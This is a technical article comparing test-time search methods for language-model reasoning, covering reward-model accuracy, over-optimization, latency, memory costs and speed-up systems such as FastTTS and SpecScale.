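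Beam search used about 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS about 11 times as many. Neither was significantly less accurate than best-of-8 across the 23 sets (p = 0.19 and 0.99), but the extra tokens brought no measurable accuracy gain on average. Greedy search with six candidates, by contrast, generated a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was only 1.1 points less accurate.

The MCTS average also depends heavily on one test set. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, MCTS scored 31.7 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for best-of-8 and 73.6 percent for one of the beam searches. A score this low on only one set looks more like a technical fault than a weakness of the method. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0 percent and best-of-8 72.6 percent, a gain of only 0.4 points for 11 times the tokens.

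Tree search compared better with best-of-8 on the two AIME sets, which have 60 problems in total. MCTS solved 15, beam search 14 and best-of-8 only nine. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 13 problems, so even a perfect selector would have solved fewer than MCTS. This agrees with Snell and colleagues, who found that search helps most on harder problems. But 60 problems is a small sample, and best-of-N could have found some of the same solutions with as many tokens as MCTS. On OlympiadBench, which is also difficult, best-of-8 did slightly better than both MCTS and beam search.

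### Why the highest score is often too high

A search that picks the step with the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick one that the reward model has overrated. Suppose the policy model writes eight candidate steps, one with a true value of 0.8 and seven with a true value of 0.4. The reward model's scores are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The strong step outscores any given weak step 92 percent of the time. The search selects it only if it outscores all seven weak steps, which happens 71 percent of the time. With 19 weak steps, the rate falls to 56 percent. If the search makes five such choices in a row, each among eight candidates, it picks the strong step every time in only 18 percent of cases.

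The winning score also tends to overestimate the step's true value. If all eight steps had a true value of 0.5, the highest score would average about 0.78, and the search would treat that step as promising even though it was no better than the rest.

Best-of-N and beam search both select solutions by noisy scores, but best-of-N selects only once, after the solutions are complete and the reward model can score all the reasoning. Beam search selects after every step and permanently discards the rest. If a correct partial solution has a 95 percent chance of surviving each of eight such cuts, it survives all eight only 66 percent of the time. Pruning frees compute for more continuations of the remaining partial solutions, but this is worthwhile only if the early scores are accurate enough.

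The reward model that Cinquin and colleagues tested seems to be less accurate earlier in a solution. The correlation between its scores and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the early steps do not settle whether a solution will succeed. If a reward model always gave the exact value, its correlation with the outcome would equal the standard deviation of the values divided by that of the outcomes. If half of all attempts succeed, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so early values with a standard deviation of 0.185 would give a correlation of 0.37 even without scoring errors. Solutions also averaged about ten steps, so the measurements from ten steps before the end come only from the longer solutions, which probably belong to harder problems. The decline therefore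 doesn't prove that the reward model judges early steps badly. A search that prunes still has a practical problem, because early scores predict the outcome less well. STILL-1's pre-expansion is a response to this problem.

The scores were also less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The reward model was trained on data from MATH and GSM8K, and the correlation between its last-step scores and correctness was 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K, but 0.31 on AQuA and 0.14 on CARP. Familiarity is only part of the explanation, because the correlation was as high as 0.70 on some other sets outside the training data, such as SVAMP. Averaged over many sets, the gap in correlation between familiar and unfamiliar problems persisted through most of a solution and closed only about 30 steps before the end, where both correlations were low.

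Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain why this is hard to avoid. The number of possible partial texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model has to score texts unlike any in its training data. Even a small change of wording produces a new text, which helps explain why rewording can change the score even when the meaning stays the same. They discuss training a policy model with rewards, but a search that samples hundreds of candidates also reaches unusual texts and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

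### Over-optimization

When a system selects too strongly for an imperfect score, the score can keep rising while the solutions get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. Snell and colleagues think it is why their beam search lost accuracy on easy problems. Their searches sometimes preferred solutions that were padded with repetition or had only one or two steps. The researchers also blame over-optimization for the poor results of lookahead search, which they consider the strongest optimizer of the score. When they tried a reward model trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspect this happened because PaLM 2's solutions were too different from the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset.

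STILL-1 gives a small example without a tree. Jiang and colleagues built one reward model directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another from a copy that they had first trained on mathematics. They then used each to choose among N samples on MATH-OAI:

| Starting point of the reward model | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 60.8% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
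| Llama after mathematics training | 60.0% | 65.2% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 66.6% |

With the original Llama, accuracy peaked at five samples and then fell by 1.8 points. After the model was trained on mathematics, accuracy was still rising at 40 samples. Each change amounts to only a few problems, so the exact peak means little, but the results fit the expectation that search can benefit from more candidates when the reward model is better.

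### How accurate the reward model has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, simulated reward models of different accuracy to find when tree search becomes worthwhile. The policy model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short Python programs to solve grade-school problems. The simulated reward model computed a score s for each program by comparing its result with the correct one. It returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so τ set an upper limit on its accuracy.

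In the researchers' comparison, tree search with rollouts did consistently worse than best-of-5 when τ was 0.8 or less. Its accuracy rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake best-of-5.

The sharp rise probably comes partly from how this search scores steps. Each new step gets the highest score among its rollouts, so one false high score is enough to make a bad step look perfect. For a step with five wrong rollouts, the chance of at least one false perfect score is 67 percent at τ = 0.8 and 41 percent at τ = 0.9. A search that averaged its rollouts, as STILL-1 does, might tolerate a less accurate reward model. The simulated errors are also unusually severe, because they turn the best possible score into the worst. The 90 percent threshold therefore applies to this search and these tasks, and may differ for other systems.

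Real reward models in the study mostly fell short of 90 percent accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect query, CodeLlama-13B scored the correct one higher in 58 percent of pairs on Spider, a set of database questions, and in 49 percent on the harder set Bird, which is no better than guessing. In half of a sample of its mistakes on Bird, the model preferred a query that did not run. Rejecting such queries and showing the model the results of running the others raised its accuracy to 84 percent on Spider and 80 percent on Bird.

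Chen and colleagues then used their strongest practical reward models in complete systems and compared them with a perfect one:

| Reward model and method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical, best-of-5 | 70.3% | 23.7% | 47.6% |
| Practical, tree search | 67.5% | 21.7% | 51.0% |
| Perfect, best-of-5 | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| Perfect, tree search | 76.2% | 29.3% | 73.0% |

With the practical reward models, tree search was behind on both database sets. It was ahead on GSM8K, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems because it was slow. With a perfect reward model, it led on all three sets, although only the lead on Spider was significant.

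Best-of-5 sometimes found the right program when tree search did not. At least half of these failures on each set occurred because the reward model scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once an incorrect partial program had a high score, the search kept extending it and explored few alternatives. In the other cases, the search stopped before finding a correct program. A larger search budget could fix those, but it would also produce more wrong programs for the reward model to overrate.

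### When more search makes the answer worse

A larger budget should at least not hurt, yet it can. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested the AlphaZero-style search of Feng and colleagues with larger budgets than before. They used Llama2-7B, a weak model by 2026 standards, with a value network (a reward model that estimates value). They also built a modified search called ReSCALE:

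| Task and budget per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 to 2,000 tokens | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000 to 8,000 tokens | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000 to 18,000 tokens | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, 200 to 2,000 tokens | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000 to 6,000 tokens | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The older method's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.1 points between the medium and the large budget. The researchers inspected search trees from problems the method got wrong and found that it had spent most of its visits on a few steps. A step that looks good early attracts more visits, and those visits count in its favour because the method favours the most-visited step at the root. A larger budget therefore makes the imbalance worse.

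ReSCALE divides the budget at the root by sequential halving. Suppose there are eight candidate first steps and a budget of 24 simulations, each equivalent to one round of MCTS. The search works as follows:

1. It runs one simulation for each of the eight steps and drops the four that score worst.
2. It runs two simulations for each of the four that remain and drops two.
3. It runs four simulations for each of the last two and selects the better one.

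Each of these three stages uses eight simulations. This prevents most of the simulations from going to a step just because it scored well early, and it gives the closest decisions the most evidence. ReSCALE also adds random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the steps' log probabilities, which lets it sample steps without repeats. In a test on GSM8K, the full method reached 60.1 percent accuracy. Removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

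ReSCALE stops the decline but doesn't make large budgets worthwhile on GSM8K. Going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens and added half a point of accuracy, which is less than the variation between settings. With the smallest budget, ReSCALE was slightly worse than the method it replaces.

In the same experiment, both tree searches scored higher than best-of-32 sampling with fewer tokens, one of the better results for tree search over sampling. Best-of-32, with the same value network choosing among the samples, reached 53.4 percent on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens and 54.1 percent on the Game of 24 with about 2,500. Tree search's lead was small on GSM8K and very large on the Game of 24, which suits tree search unusually well.

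### Better scores, and better use of them

A better reward model should help tree search, but it also improves best-of-N. On MATH-OAI, Jiang and colleagues got 71.2 percent accuracy using best-of-20 with a Qwen-based reward model, slightly higher than the 70.8 percent that STILL-1 reached using tree search with a weaker Llama-based one. For a developer choosing between the two, changing the reward model would have been simpler than adding tree search.

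Tree search might still gain more than best-of-N from accurate scores. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on Spider, tree search trailed best-of-N by 2.8 points, but with a perfect reward model it led by 5.2. Real reward models can get closer to perfect when a program can check part of the work, for example by running a query.

Another remedy is for the search to account for the uncertainty in each score. Suppose that steps have an average value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. One step scores 0.9 from a reward model whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and another scores 0.8 with an error of only 0.05. The standard statistical correction pulls each score towards the average, and pulls less reliable scores further. The corrected estimates are 0.64 and 0.77, so the search should prefer the step with the lower original score. This requires the reward model to estimate how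 reliable each score is, which is difficult on unfamiliar problems, where the correction matters most.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, change what the search tries to estimate. Most searches that use rollouts rank a partial solution by their average reward. But a system that returns only its best solution should care about the highest reward it can expect from the remaining budget. The method works in two rounds:

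1. The policy model writes K partial solutions and m rollouts from each.
2. For each partial solution, the method fits the upper end of a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to the best rewards. It predicts the highest of N rewards as μ + σ · E(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.
3. The policy model spends the remaining N − Km rollouts on the partial solution with the highest prediction.
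4. The system returns the solution with the highest reward.

For example, E(100) is about 2.5, so a partial solution with a mean reward of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a predicted best reward of 0.73 over 100 rollouts. One with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a predicted best reward of 0.88. Ranking by mean reward would pick the first, but this method picks the second.

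Li and colleagues prove that, if the upper tail follows a bell curve, the prediction error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / m). In their experiments with several language models and reward models, the method found higher rewards than best-of-N with the same budget. These results measure reward, not whether the answers were correct. The method deliberately looks for partial solutions with extreme scores, and some of the spread in scores may come from errors in the reward model. It could therefore make over-optimization worse even when it finds higher rewards.

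### Models that already reason at length

Most of these experiments used policy models that write short solutions and rarely revise them. A model that writes a long chain of thought can already abandon one approach and try another, so an external search has less room to improve its accuracy. Recent studies of such models mostly compare longer reasoning with independent samples, and provide little direct evidence about tree search.

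In an early version of this comparison, Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its previous answers and found that N revisions in sequence were slightly more accurate than N separate attempts. When the model generated 128 answers per problem, a single sequence of revisions worked best on easy problems. Several separate sequences worked better on harder ones, presumably because revising an answer helps little when the whole approach is wrong. The model also turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones in the next revision, so the system still needed a vote or a reward model to pick an answer from the sequence.

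*Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports a similar advantage for longer reasoning with newer models. Its method alternates between reasoning and summarising, which lets a model reason well beyond the usual length of its chain of thought. For both a Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the method, extending one line of reasoning used computation better than taking a majority vote over 16 parallel ones. Majority voting is a weaker baseline than reward-guided search, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from tree search.

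*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) applies search to reasoning models. One estimator predicts whether a line of reasoning is likely to succeed, and another uses the model's hidden states to estimate how far it has progressed towards an answer. The search favors paths that score well on both, with the aim of reaching correct answers through shorter reasoning. The progress estimator only has to rank the branches correctly, not predict their exact length. Predicting success is probably harder, because pruning at the first visible mistake would discard some lines of reasoning that would have corrected it.

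## Where the time goes

Comparisons of search methods usually count tokens or sampled solutions. These counts measure how much work the GPU does, which can be a poor guide to how long the user waits. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of thought with a majority vote over several solutions, using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. To reach about 83 percent accuracy, the single chain needed a ninth as many tokens, but the vote finished 1.6 times as fast.

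### Latency, throughput and total computation

Average latency can hide very slow requests, so service operators also look at tail latency, often the p99, which only the slowest 1 percent of requests exceed. If 98 of 100 requests take 20 seconds and the other two take ten minutes, the median is 20 seconds and the mean is about 32 seconds, but the p99 is ten minutes.

Total computation is the amount of work each answer requires. A tree search can have high token throughput but still produce answers slowly, because it discards much of the text it generates. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore consider goodput more useful than throughput in *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*.

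In the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the long chain used one-ninth as many tokens as the vote but generated them at one-sixteenth of the speed. It should therefore have taken 16/9, or about 1.8, times as long, which is close to the measured ratio of 1.6.

Voting is fast because the GPU can add a token to many solutions each time it reads the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB. A GPU that reads 3.2 TB per second needs 0.02 seconds to read them once, so it can generate at most 50 tokens per second for a single solution. In the experiment, going from one solution to 16 in parallel added almost no latency and raised accuracy by nearly 10 percent. With 64 solutions, the larger KV cache slowed the model slightly and accuracy barely improved.

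### A worked estimate

The latency of a search depends on which pieces of text have to wait for others. If candidate i at step t has Lₜ,ᵢ tokens, the model writes v tokens per second of each text, and a scoring call takes c seconds, then beam search takes

T = Σₜ ( maxᵢ Lₜ,ᵢ / v + c )

For serial MCTS with one new step of aᵣ tokens and one rollout of bᵣ tokens in each round r, the time is

T = Σᵣ ( (aᵣ + bᵣ) / v + c )

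Here is an invented example. The model writes 50 tokens per second of each text, and a scoring call takes 0.1 seconds. A solution has 10 steps, which average 100 tokens, but the slowest candidate at each step has 200. The methods then take:

- One short chain: 10 × 100 / 50 = 20 seconds.
- Beam search: 10 × (200 / 50 + 0.1) = 41 seconds.
- MCTS with 32 serial rounds, each with a 100-token step and a 500-token rollout: 32 × (600 / 50 + 0.1) = about 387 seconds.
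- A long chain of thought of 8,000 tokens: 8,000 / 50 = 160 seconds.

To compare total computation as well, suppose that beam search has eight candidates per step, and add best-of-8 with a longest solution of 1,300 tokens:

| Method | Tokens written in series | Total tokens | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short chain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 s |
| Best-of-8 | 1,300 | 8,000 | 26 s |
| Beam search, 8 candidates | 2,000 | 8,000 | 41 s |
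| Long chain of thought | 8,000 | 8,000 | 160 s |
| Serial MCTS, 32 rounds | 19,200 | 19,200 | 387 s |

Best-of-8, beam search and the long chain each generate 8,000 tokens, but the long chain takes about six times as long as best-of-8. Single-pass reasoning is therefore slow too, and a chain of 20,000 tokens would take longer than the MCTS in this example.

Reasoning also slows commercial models. *FinRetrieval* (2026) tested AI agents that look up financial data with software tools. With reasoning switched on, all the models took 25 to 45 seconds per query. Reasoning raised the median for OpenAI's model from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, while the models from Anthropic and Google took only about 1.2 times as long as before. Reported token use rose by at most 20 percent for any model, so one could not have predicted OpenAI's slowdown from the token counts.

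The worked estimate leaves out queueing time, the time to read the prompt and any limit on memory. It also assumes that writing speed stays the same however many texts the GPU handles and however long they get. That speed may be optimistic, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured only 22.7 tokens per second for a single chain from their 32-billion-parameter model, which would more than double all the writing times. Real searches could also take less time than estimated, because MCTS rollouts get shorter as the search moves deeper into the tree and some searches stop early.

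The estimate also ignores the time tools take. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that an agent's total time is the sum of generation time and tool time over all its steps, so it is not proportional to the number of tokens. If every step in the example also ran a five-second program, the short chain would take 70 seconds. Beam search would take 91 seconds if it could run the programs for all candidates at once, which is 1.3 times as long as the short chain instead of about twice as long.

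### Waiting for the slowest candidate

Best-of-N waits for its slowest solution once, at the end, but beam search waits for the slowest candidate at every step. Suppose one solution has steps of 50 and 200 tokens and another has steps of 200 and 50. Both are 250 tokens long, so best-of-2 finishes in the time it takes to generate 250 tokens. If the two have to wait for each other after the first step, they take as long as 400 tokens, because each step lasts until the 200-token candidate is done.

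Adding candidates makes these waits longer even on a GPU with unlimited capacity, because the longest of many steps is usually longer than the longest of a few. If step lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 tokens, the longest of four would average 208 tokens and the longest of 32 would average 406. Real step lengths may not follow this distribution, but the longest still grows with the number of candidates.

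Jeong and colleagues measured the waiting time in beam search with four and eight candidates, running one problem at a time on an A100 GPU with a 3-billion-parameter policy model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Over 100 problems from each of GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the median share of running time spent waiting was roughly 20 to 55 percent, depending on the test set and the number of candidates, and was higher on harder problems. In the invented example, a candidate of average length finishes 2 seconds into a 4.1-second step and then waits 2 seconds for the slowest. This wait is 49 percent of the step, towards the upper end of the measured range.

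The GPU also becomes less efficient during the wait, because it still reads all the weights for each new token while fewer and fewer texts share that work. Chen, Liang and colleagues found that GPU activity peaked at the start of each generation phase and declined until the slowest path finished, but stayed high during scoring. In *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that candidates at the same depth varied more in length for a DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME problems than for an older mathematics model on MATH-500. If this is typical, beam search will waste more time with models that reason at length.

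Counting only tokens leaves out these waits. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) timed both generation and scoring on one A100, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Beam search was the most accurate method they tried, but it used far more tokens and time than best-of-N or majority voting.

### Rounds that depend on earlier rounds

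Serial MCTS can't begin a round until it has the scores from the previous one, so the delays add up even when each reasoning step is short. Zhong and colleagues found that steps typically had 50 to 100 tokens, but a search often needed hundreds of steps. For example, generating 200 steps of 75 tokens each, one after another, at 50 tokens per second takes 300 seconds.

STILL-1 generates three children per node and five rollouts per child, so each of its rounds has more parallel work than a round of the MCTS in the worked estimate. Suppose the longest child has 200 tokens and the longest of the 15 rollouts has 700. At 50 tokens per second, a round takes about 18 seconds, and seven rounds take 127 seconds. Writing the same 105 rollouts one at a time, at an average of 500 tokens each, would take 1,050 seconds. Running the rollouts in parallel saves most of that time but doesn't reduce the computation,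 because the search still writes about 55,000 tokens.

The number of rounds also varies from problem to problem, which produces a long latency tail. Kim and colleagues ran serial MCTS with up to 32 rollouts and found that its latency was long and hard to predict. Stopping as soon as a solution scores high enough makes easy problems much faster, but hard ones still use the whole budget. With the numbers in the worked estimate, a search that succeeds in the first round takes 12 seconds and one that never succeeds takes 387 seconds.

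Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of slow search, which keep the user waiting equally long. In one, later rollouts find a better solution, so the extra time is useful. In the other, every rollout scores poorly and the search runs out of budget without solving the problem.

A slow search does not necessarily use a lot of computation. In Kim and colleagues' tests, MCTS with 12 rollouts generated fewer tokens than beam search, whereas Cinquin and colleagues' MCTS generated about four times as many. The budget and the design of the search probably explain much of the difference. In Kim and colleagues' version, the steps of a rollout stay in the tree and later rounds can continue from them, whereas a search that uses rollouts only to estimate values makes less use of the same text.

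### Memory for branches and for a second model

Each branch adds the tokens it doesn't share with other branches to the KV cache. If a model needs 320 KiB of cache per token, a search with 256 partial solutions of 1,000 tokens each takes 78 GiB when the solutions share nothing. If they all share the first 800 tokens and the server stores that part once, the cache takes 16 GiB.

Two searches of the same size can run at very different speeds. *ETS* compared beam search, DVTS and REBASE on 100 MATH-500 problems, with 256 candidates per step and a 34-billion-parameter policy model. The three methods needed similar amounts of arithmetic and similar numbers of model calls, but REBASE took substantially longer to run. Its partial solutions are more varied, which helps accuracy, but they share less text and so need a larger cache, which slows the search.

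A larger cache slows the search in several ways. The GPU may have to read more data for each token. If the cache no longer fits in memory, the server has to split the candidates into groups and process them one at a time, reading the model weights again for each group. The server may also delete the cache for earlier steps and recompute it when the search needs it again. These effects should be much weaker in a search with eight candidates.

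Long solutions can fill GPU memory even without a tree. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) timed a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems, using one H100 GPU and a limit of 16,000 tokens per solution. One solution took 273 seconds, four in parallel took 288, eight took 448 and 32 took 1,434.

Memory is a likely reason why extra solutions added almost no time up to four, but noticeably more after that. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 64 GB of the GPU's 80 GB. That leaves at most 16 GB for the cache, which is enough for about 61,000 tokens at this model's 256 KiB per token, or just under four solutions of the maximum length. Running 32 solutions together was still about six times as fast as running them one after another, but a user who needed all 32 would have waited 24 minutes.

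The reward model needs memory too. Together, two 7-billion-parameter models take 28 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than the 24 GB of the consumer GPU that Chen, Liang and colleagues used. Even when both models fit, they have to share the remaining memory. A shortage slows the policy model more, because it needs a large cache to generate many texts at once. Chen, Liang and colleagues found that the reward model reached 80 percent of its top speed with less than 1 GB of cache, while the policy model needed five to ten times as much to reach 80 percent of its own. On a larger system the reward model can have its own GPUs, but the policy model then can't use them. Kim and colleagues used two of their four GPUs for the reward model.

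### How long scoring takes

Scoring can take a negligible amount of time or more time than writing the solutions. It depends mainly on whether the reward model only reads or also writes. Montgomery and colleagues timed a discriminative model with 1.5 billion parameters and a generative one based on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which checked every solution twice:

| Solutions | Writing them | Discriminative scoring | Generative scoring, two checks each |
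|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 0.05 s | 552 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 0.21 s | 657 s |
| 8 | 448 s | 0.42 s | 993 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.66 s | 3,424 s |

For 32 solutions, generative scoring took about 2,000 times as long as discriminative scoring. Part of this difference comes from model size and from checking each solution twice. The discriminative model also processed less text, because the researchers gave it only the final part of each solution, without the long reasoning. A reward model that guides a search through the reasoning itself could not skip that text.

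*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference for 16 candidates. A language model that wrote out a comparison of the candidates took about 130 seconds, while a single-layer verifier took 0.006 seconds. The verifier is fast because it reuses hidden states that the policy model has already computed.

A tree search calls the reward model repeatedly, so slow scoring delays every step. If the reward model in the worked estimate wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each score, a scoring call would take 10 seconds instead of 0.1, even with all eight checks running in parallel. The beam search would then take 140 seconds instead of 41.

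Discriminative scoring can also take a noticeable share of the time in a tree search. Jeong and colleagues timed beam search with four candidates, using a policy model and a reward model of about 7 billion parameters each. Generation took about 2.3 times as long as scoring, and other work, such as scheduling, took about 7 percent of the total, so scoring took about 28 percent, compared with 2 percent in the worked estimate. Much of the other work was converting text into tokens again at every step, because the reward model's input format differs from the policy model's output format.

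### When many users share the server

The extra candidates in a beam search use spare capacity on an otherwise idle GPU. Once the GPU is processing enough texts to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied, every additional candidate slows down the rest, including other users' requests. Jeong and colleagues found that ordinary beam search with four candidates stopped gaining throughput at around 64 simultaneous requests.

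Heavy use of a server also makes latency grow faster than the load. In a simple queueing model, requests arrive at random and the server divides its capacity equally among those present. If a request would take S seconds with the whole server to itself, and u is the share of capacity in use, the average latency is

T = S / (1 − u)

At u = 0.45, the average latency is 1.8 × S. If every request needs twice the computation, S doubles and u rises to 0.9, so the average latency becomes 20 times the original S, or 11 times what it was before. A real language-model server is more complicated, but it also slows down sharply as it approaches full capacity.

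Server load can reverse the ranking of the search methods. Kim and colleagues sent mathematics problems to a server at different rates and compared serial MCTS with beam search at a beam size of eight. Beam search takes fewer serial steps, so it should be faster when the server is handling only one request. With many requests, it had the highest p99 latency and the lowest throughput of all the systems they tested. The p99 latency of serial MCTS was lower by a factor of 1.64 on average. Kim and colleagues explain that each beam search used so much of the GPUs' capacity that other requests had to queue.

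The reversal may depend on how they set up beam search. They say its computation grows with the square of the beam size, which would be true if each of eight surviving partial solutions had eight continuations, making 64 candidates per step. A search with eight candidates in total would put much less load on the server and might keep its advantage over MCTS for longer.

On a shared server, the GPU can generate text for other users while one beam search waits for its slowest candidate. The waits therefore waste less capacity than they would on a personal computer with a single user, but the user whose search is waiting still gets the answer late.

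### How much delay is acceptable

Huang, Damani and colleagues express the trade-off as a single number, the utility of using method s on question x:

U = a − λ_T · T − λ_L · L

In this formula, a is the accuracy, T the number of tokens and L the latency in seconds, while λ_T and λ_L are the penalties for each token and each second. Suppose beam search raises the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 70 percent and takes 21 seconds longer than a short chain, as in the worked estimate. If λ_T is zero, beam search is worth using as long as λ_L is less than 0.10/21, or about half a percentage point of accuracy per second. When the researchers raised the penalties, their system chose beam search for fewer questions and sent most questions to methods that need less computation.

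Even the extra 21 seconds may be too long in a conversation, and almost certainly is in a voice call. But if a hard problem would take the user an hour, it is worth waiting a few minutes for a better chance of a correct answer. Chen, Liang and colleagues estimated that a small model on a consumer GPU, using ordinary serving software, would need about 200 seconds to match the accuracy of a large cloud model. That was nearly twice the cloud model's latency, but some users might accept the delay to keep their data on their own computer.

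Delays add up when an agent calls the model repeatedly. With 20 calls in a row, the short chain in the worked estimate takes about 7 minutes, beam search 14 minutes and serial MCTS more than two hours. An agent that works overnight could still use serial MCTS if nobody needs its intermediate results.

Latency hardly matters when a developer runs large batches of independent problems, for example to generate training data. While one search waits for a score, the server can work on hundreds of others, so serial MCTS need not leave the GPU idle. The useful comparison between methods is then how much computation each needs per correct solution.

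## How search can be made faster

If waiting takes up a share w of a beam search's running time, removing the waits makes the search 1/(1 − w) times as fast. Jeong and colleagues measured median waits of roughly 20 to 55 percent of running time, so removing them would make those searches at most 1.25 to 2.2 times as fast. Larger gains require running rounds in parallel, scoring less, storing less or ending the search early.

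### Writing ahead instead of waiting

While the slowest candidate is still writing its step, the GPU has room to continue the ones that have finished. It doesn't yet know which of them the search will keep, so this is called speculation. Chen, Liang and colleagues built it into FastTTS (FlashTTS in one version of the paper), a system for running beam search and its variants on a single consumer GPU:

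1. All candidates write their current step.
2. When a candidate finishes, the policy model uses the free slot to start the next step of a finished candidate. Those whose previous step scored highest go first, because scores of consecutive steps tend to be similar.
3. When the slowest candidate finishes, the writing stops. The reward model scores the current steps and ignores the text written ahead.
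4. The search selects the survivors as usual. They keep their head start, and the system discards the text written ahead for the others.

Beam search usually needs several continuations of each candidate it keeps. FastTTS lets one copy keep all of the text written ahead, while the others keep a random portion of it and then continue differently. Keeping a large portion, about 85 percent, made the system faster. But copies that share most of a step are more alike than independently written continuations, so this setting may reduce variety, which beam search already tends to lose.

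If speculation completes a whole step, the reward model can score the current step and the next one in a single call. This was the main reason scoring time fell by 75 to 85 percent on average.

The researchers tested FastTTS on AIME and AMC competition problems, one at a time, on an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory. They paired policy and reward models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and used 8 to 512 candidates. FastTTS reduced latency by 38 to 68 percent compared with the same search on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Goodput, which they define as the average length of a solution divided by the average time to complete it, rose by a factor of 2.2 on average and 5.4 at most. Accuracy was about the same. Speculation often contributed the most to these gains, but better use of memory also helped.

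Zhong and colleagues use a similar idea in SPEX, which works with several search algorithms. For REBASE, which gives higher-scored partial solutions more continuations, SPEX predicts the selection by applying REBASE's formula to the candidates that have finished so far. It stops a speculative branch as soon as the real selection rules that branch out. SPEX made searches with REBASE and the algorithm from *ETS* 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. The gain was smaller with more candidates or more simultaneous problems, because the GPU had less spare capacity.

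### Speculation on a busy server

On a shared server, text written ahead for one user takes capacity from the others. Jeong and colleagues measured this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100 GPU. With a beam size of four, an ordinary search had about three candidates running at any time, and a speculative one had about six. The reward model also received two to three times as many calls, because each candidate asked for a score as soon as it finished. Above about eight simultaneous requests, plain speculation was slower per token than no speculation. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the crossover at 32 requests.)

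Their system, SpecScale, published in September 2026, keeps the speculation but reduces the extra work in three ways.

One way SpecScale speeds up search is early pruning. If the search will keep two candidates and two have already scored 0.9 and 0.8, a third that scores 0.7 cannot be selected, so SpecScale stops extending it without waiting for the remaining scores. This doesn't change which candidates are selected, but a second pruning rule can. Once enough candidates have a perfect score of 1.0, SpecScale selects them and drops all the others, including any that might also have scored 1.0. Since short steps finish first, this rule probably favours them.

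A second way to make search faster is shared decoding. Candidates that start from the same text often begin with the same words. A server with a shared KV cache stores those words once, but it still runs the model separately for each candidate. SpecScale runs the model once for all candidates whose text is identical so far and draws a separate next token for each from the resulting probabilities. If three of four candidates draw "the" and one draws "we", it continues with two texts, one of which stands for three candidates. The results have the same probabilities as four independent samples. At a temperature of 0.8, 25 to 50 percent of the generated tokens were shared by several candidates.

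The third is deferred scoring. SpecScale puts finished steps from all users in a queue and scores them together when the queue reaches 2,048 tokens. It scores sooner if all continuations of one partial solution have finished, or if it has already deferred a request's scoring six times. Longer queues make scoring more efficient but delay the search. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, throughput was lower than without deferral.

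On MATH-500, with 7-billion-parameter policy and reward models, SpecScale had 2.18 times the throughput of plain speculation and 1.87 times that of FastTTS. Both were weak baselines on a busy server, and the FastTTS tested was a partial reimplementation without the memory techniques that help it on small GPUs. SpecScale had 1.43 times the throughput of ordinary beam search with eight candidates, or 1.51 times with the 3-billion-parameter policy model.

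Some of the gain over ordinary beam search comes from shared decoding, which the researchers note would work without speculation but which the baseline lacked. The benefit of early pruning depends on the reward model. The one paired with the Llama models gave fewer perfect scores, and with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, speculation with early pruning alone was still slower than ordinary beam search.

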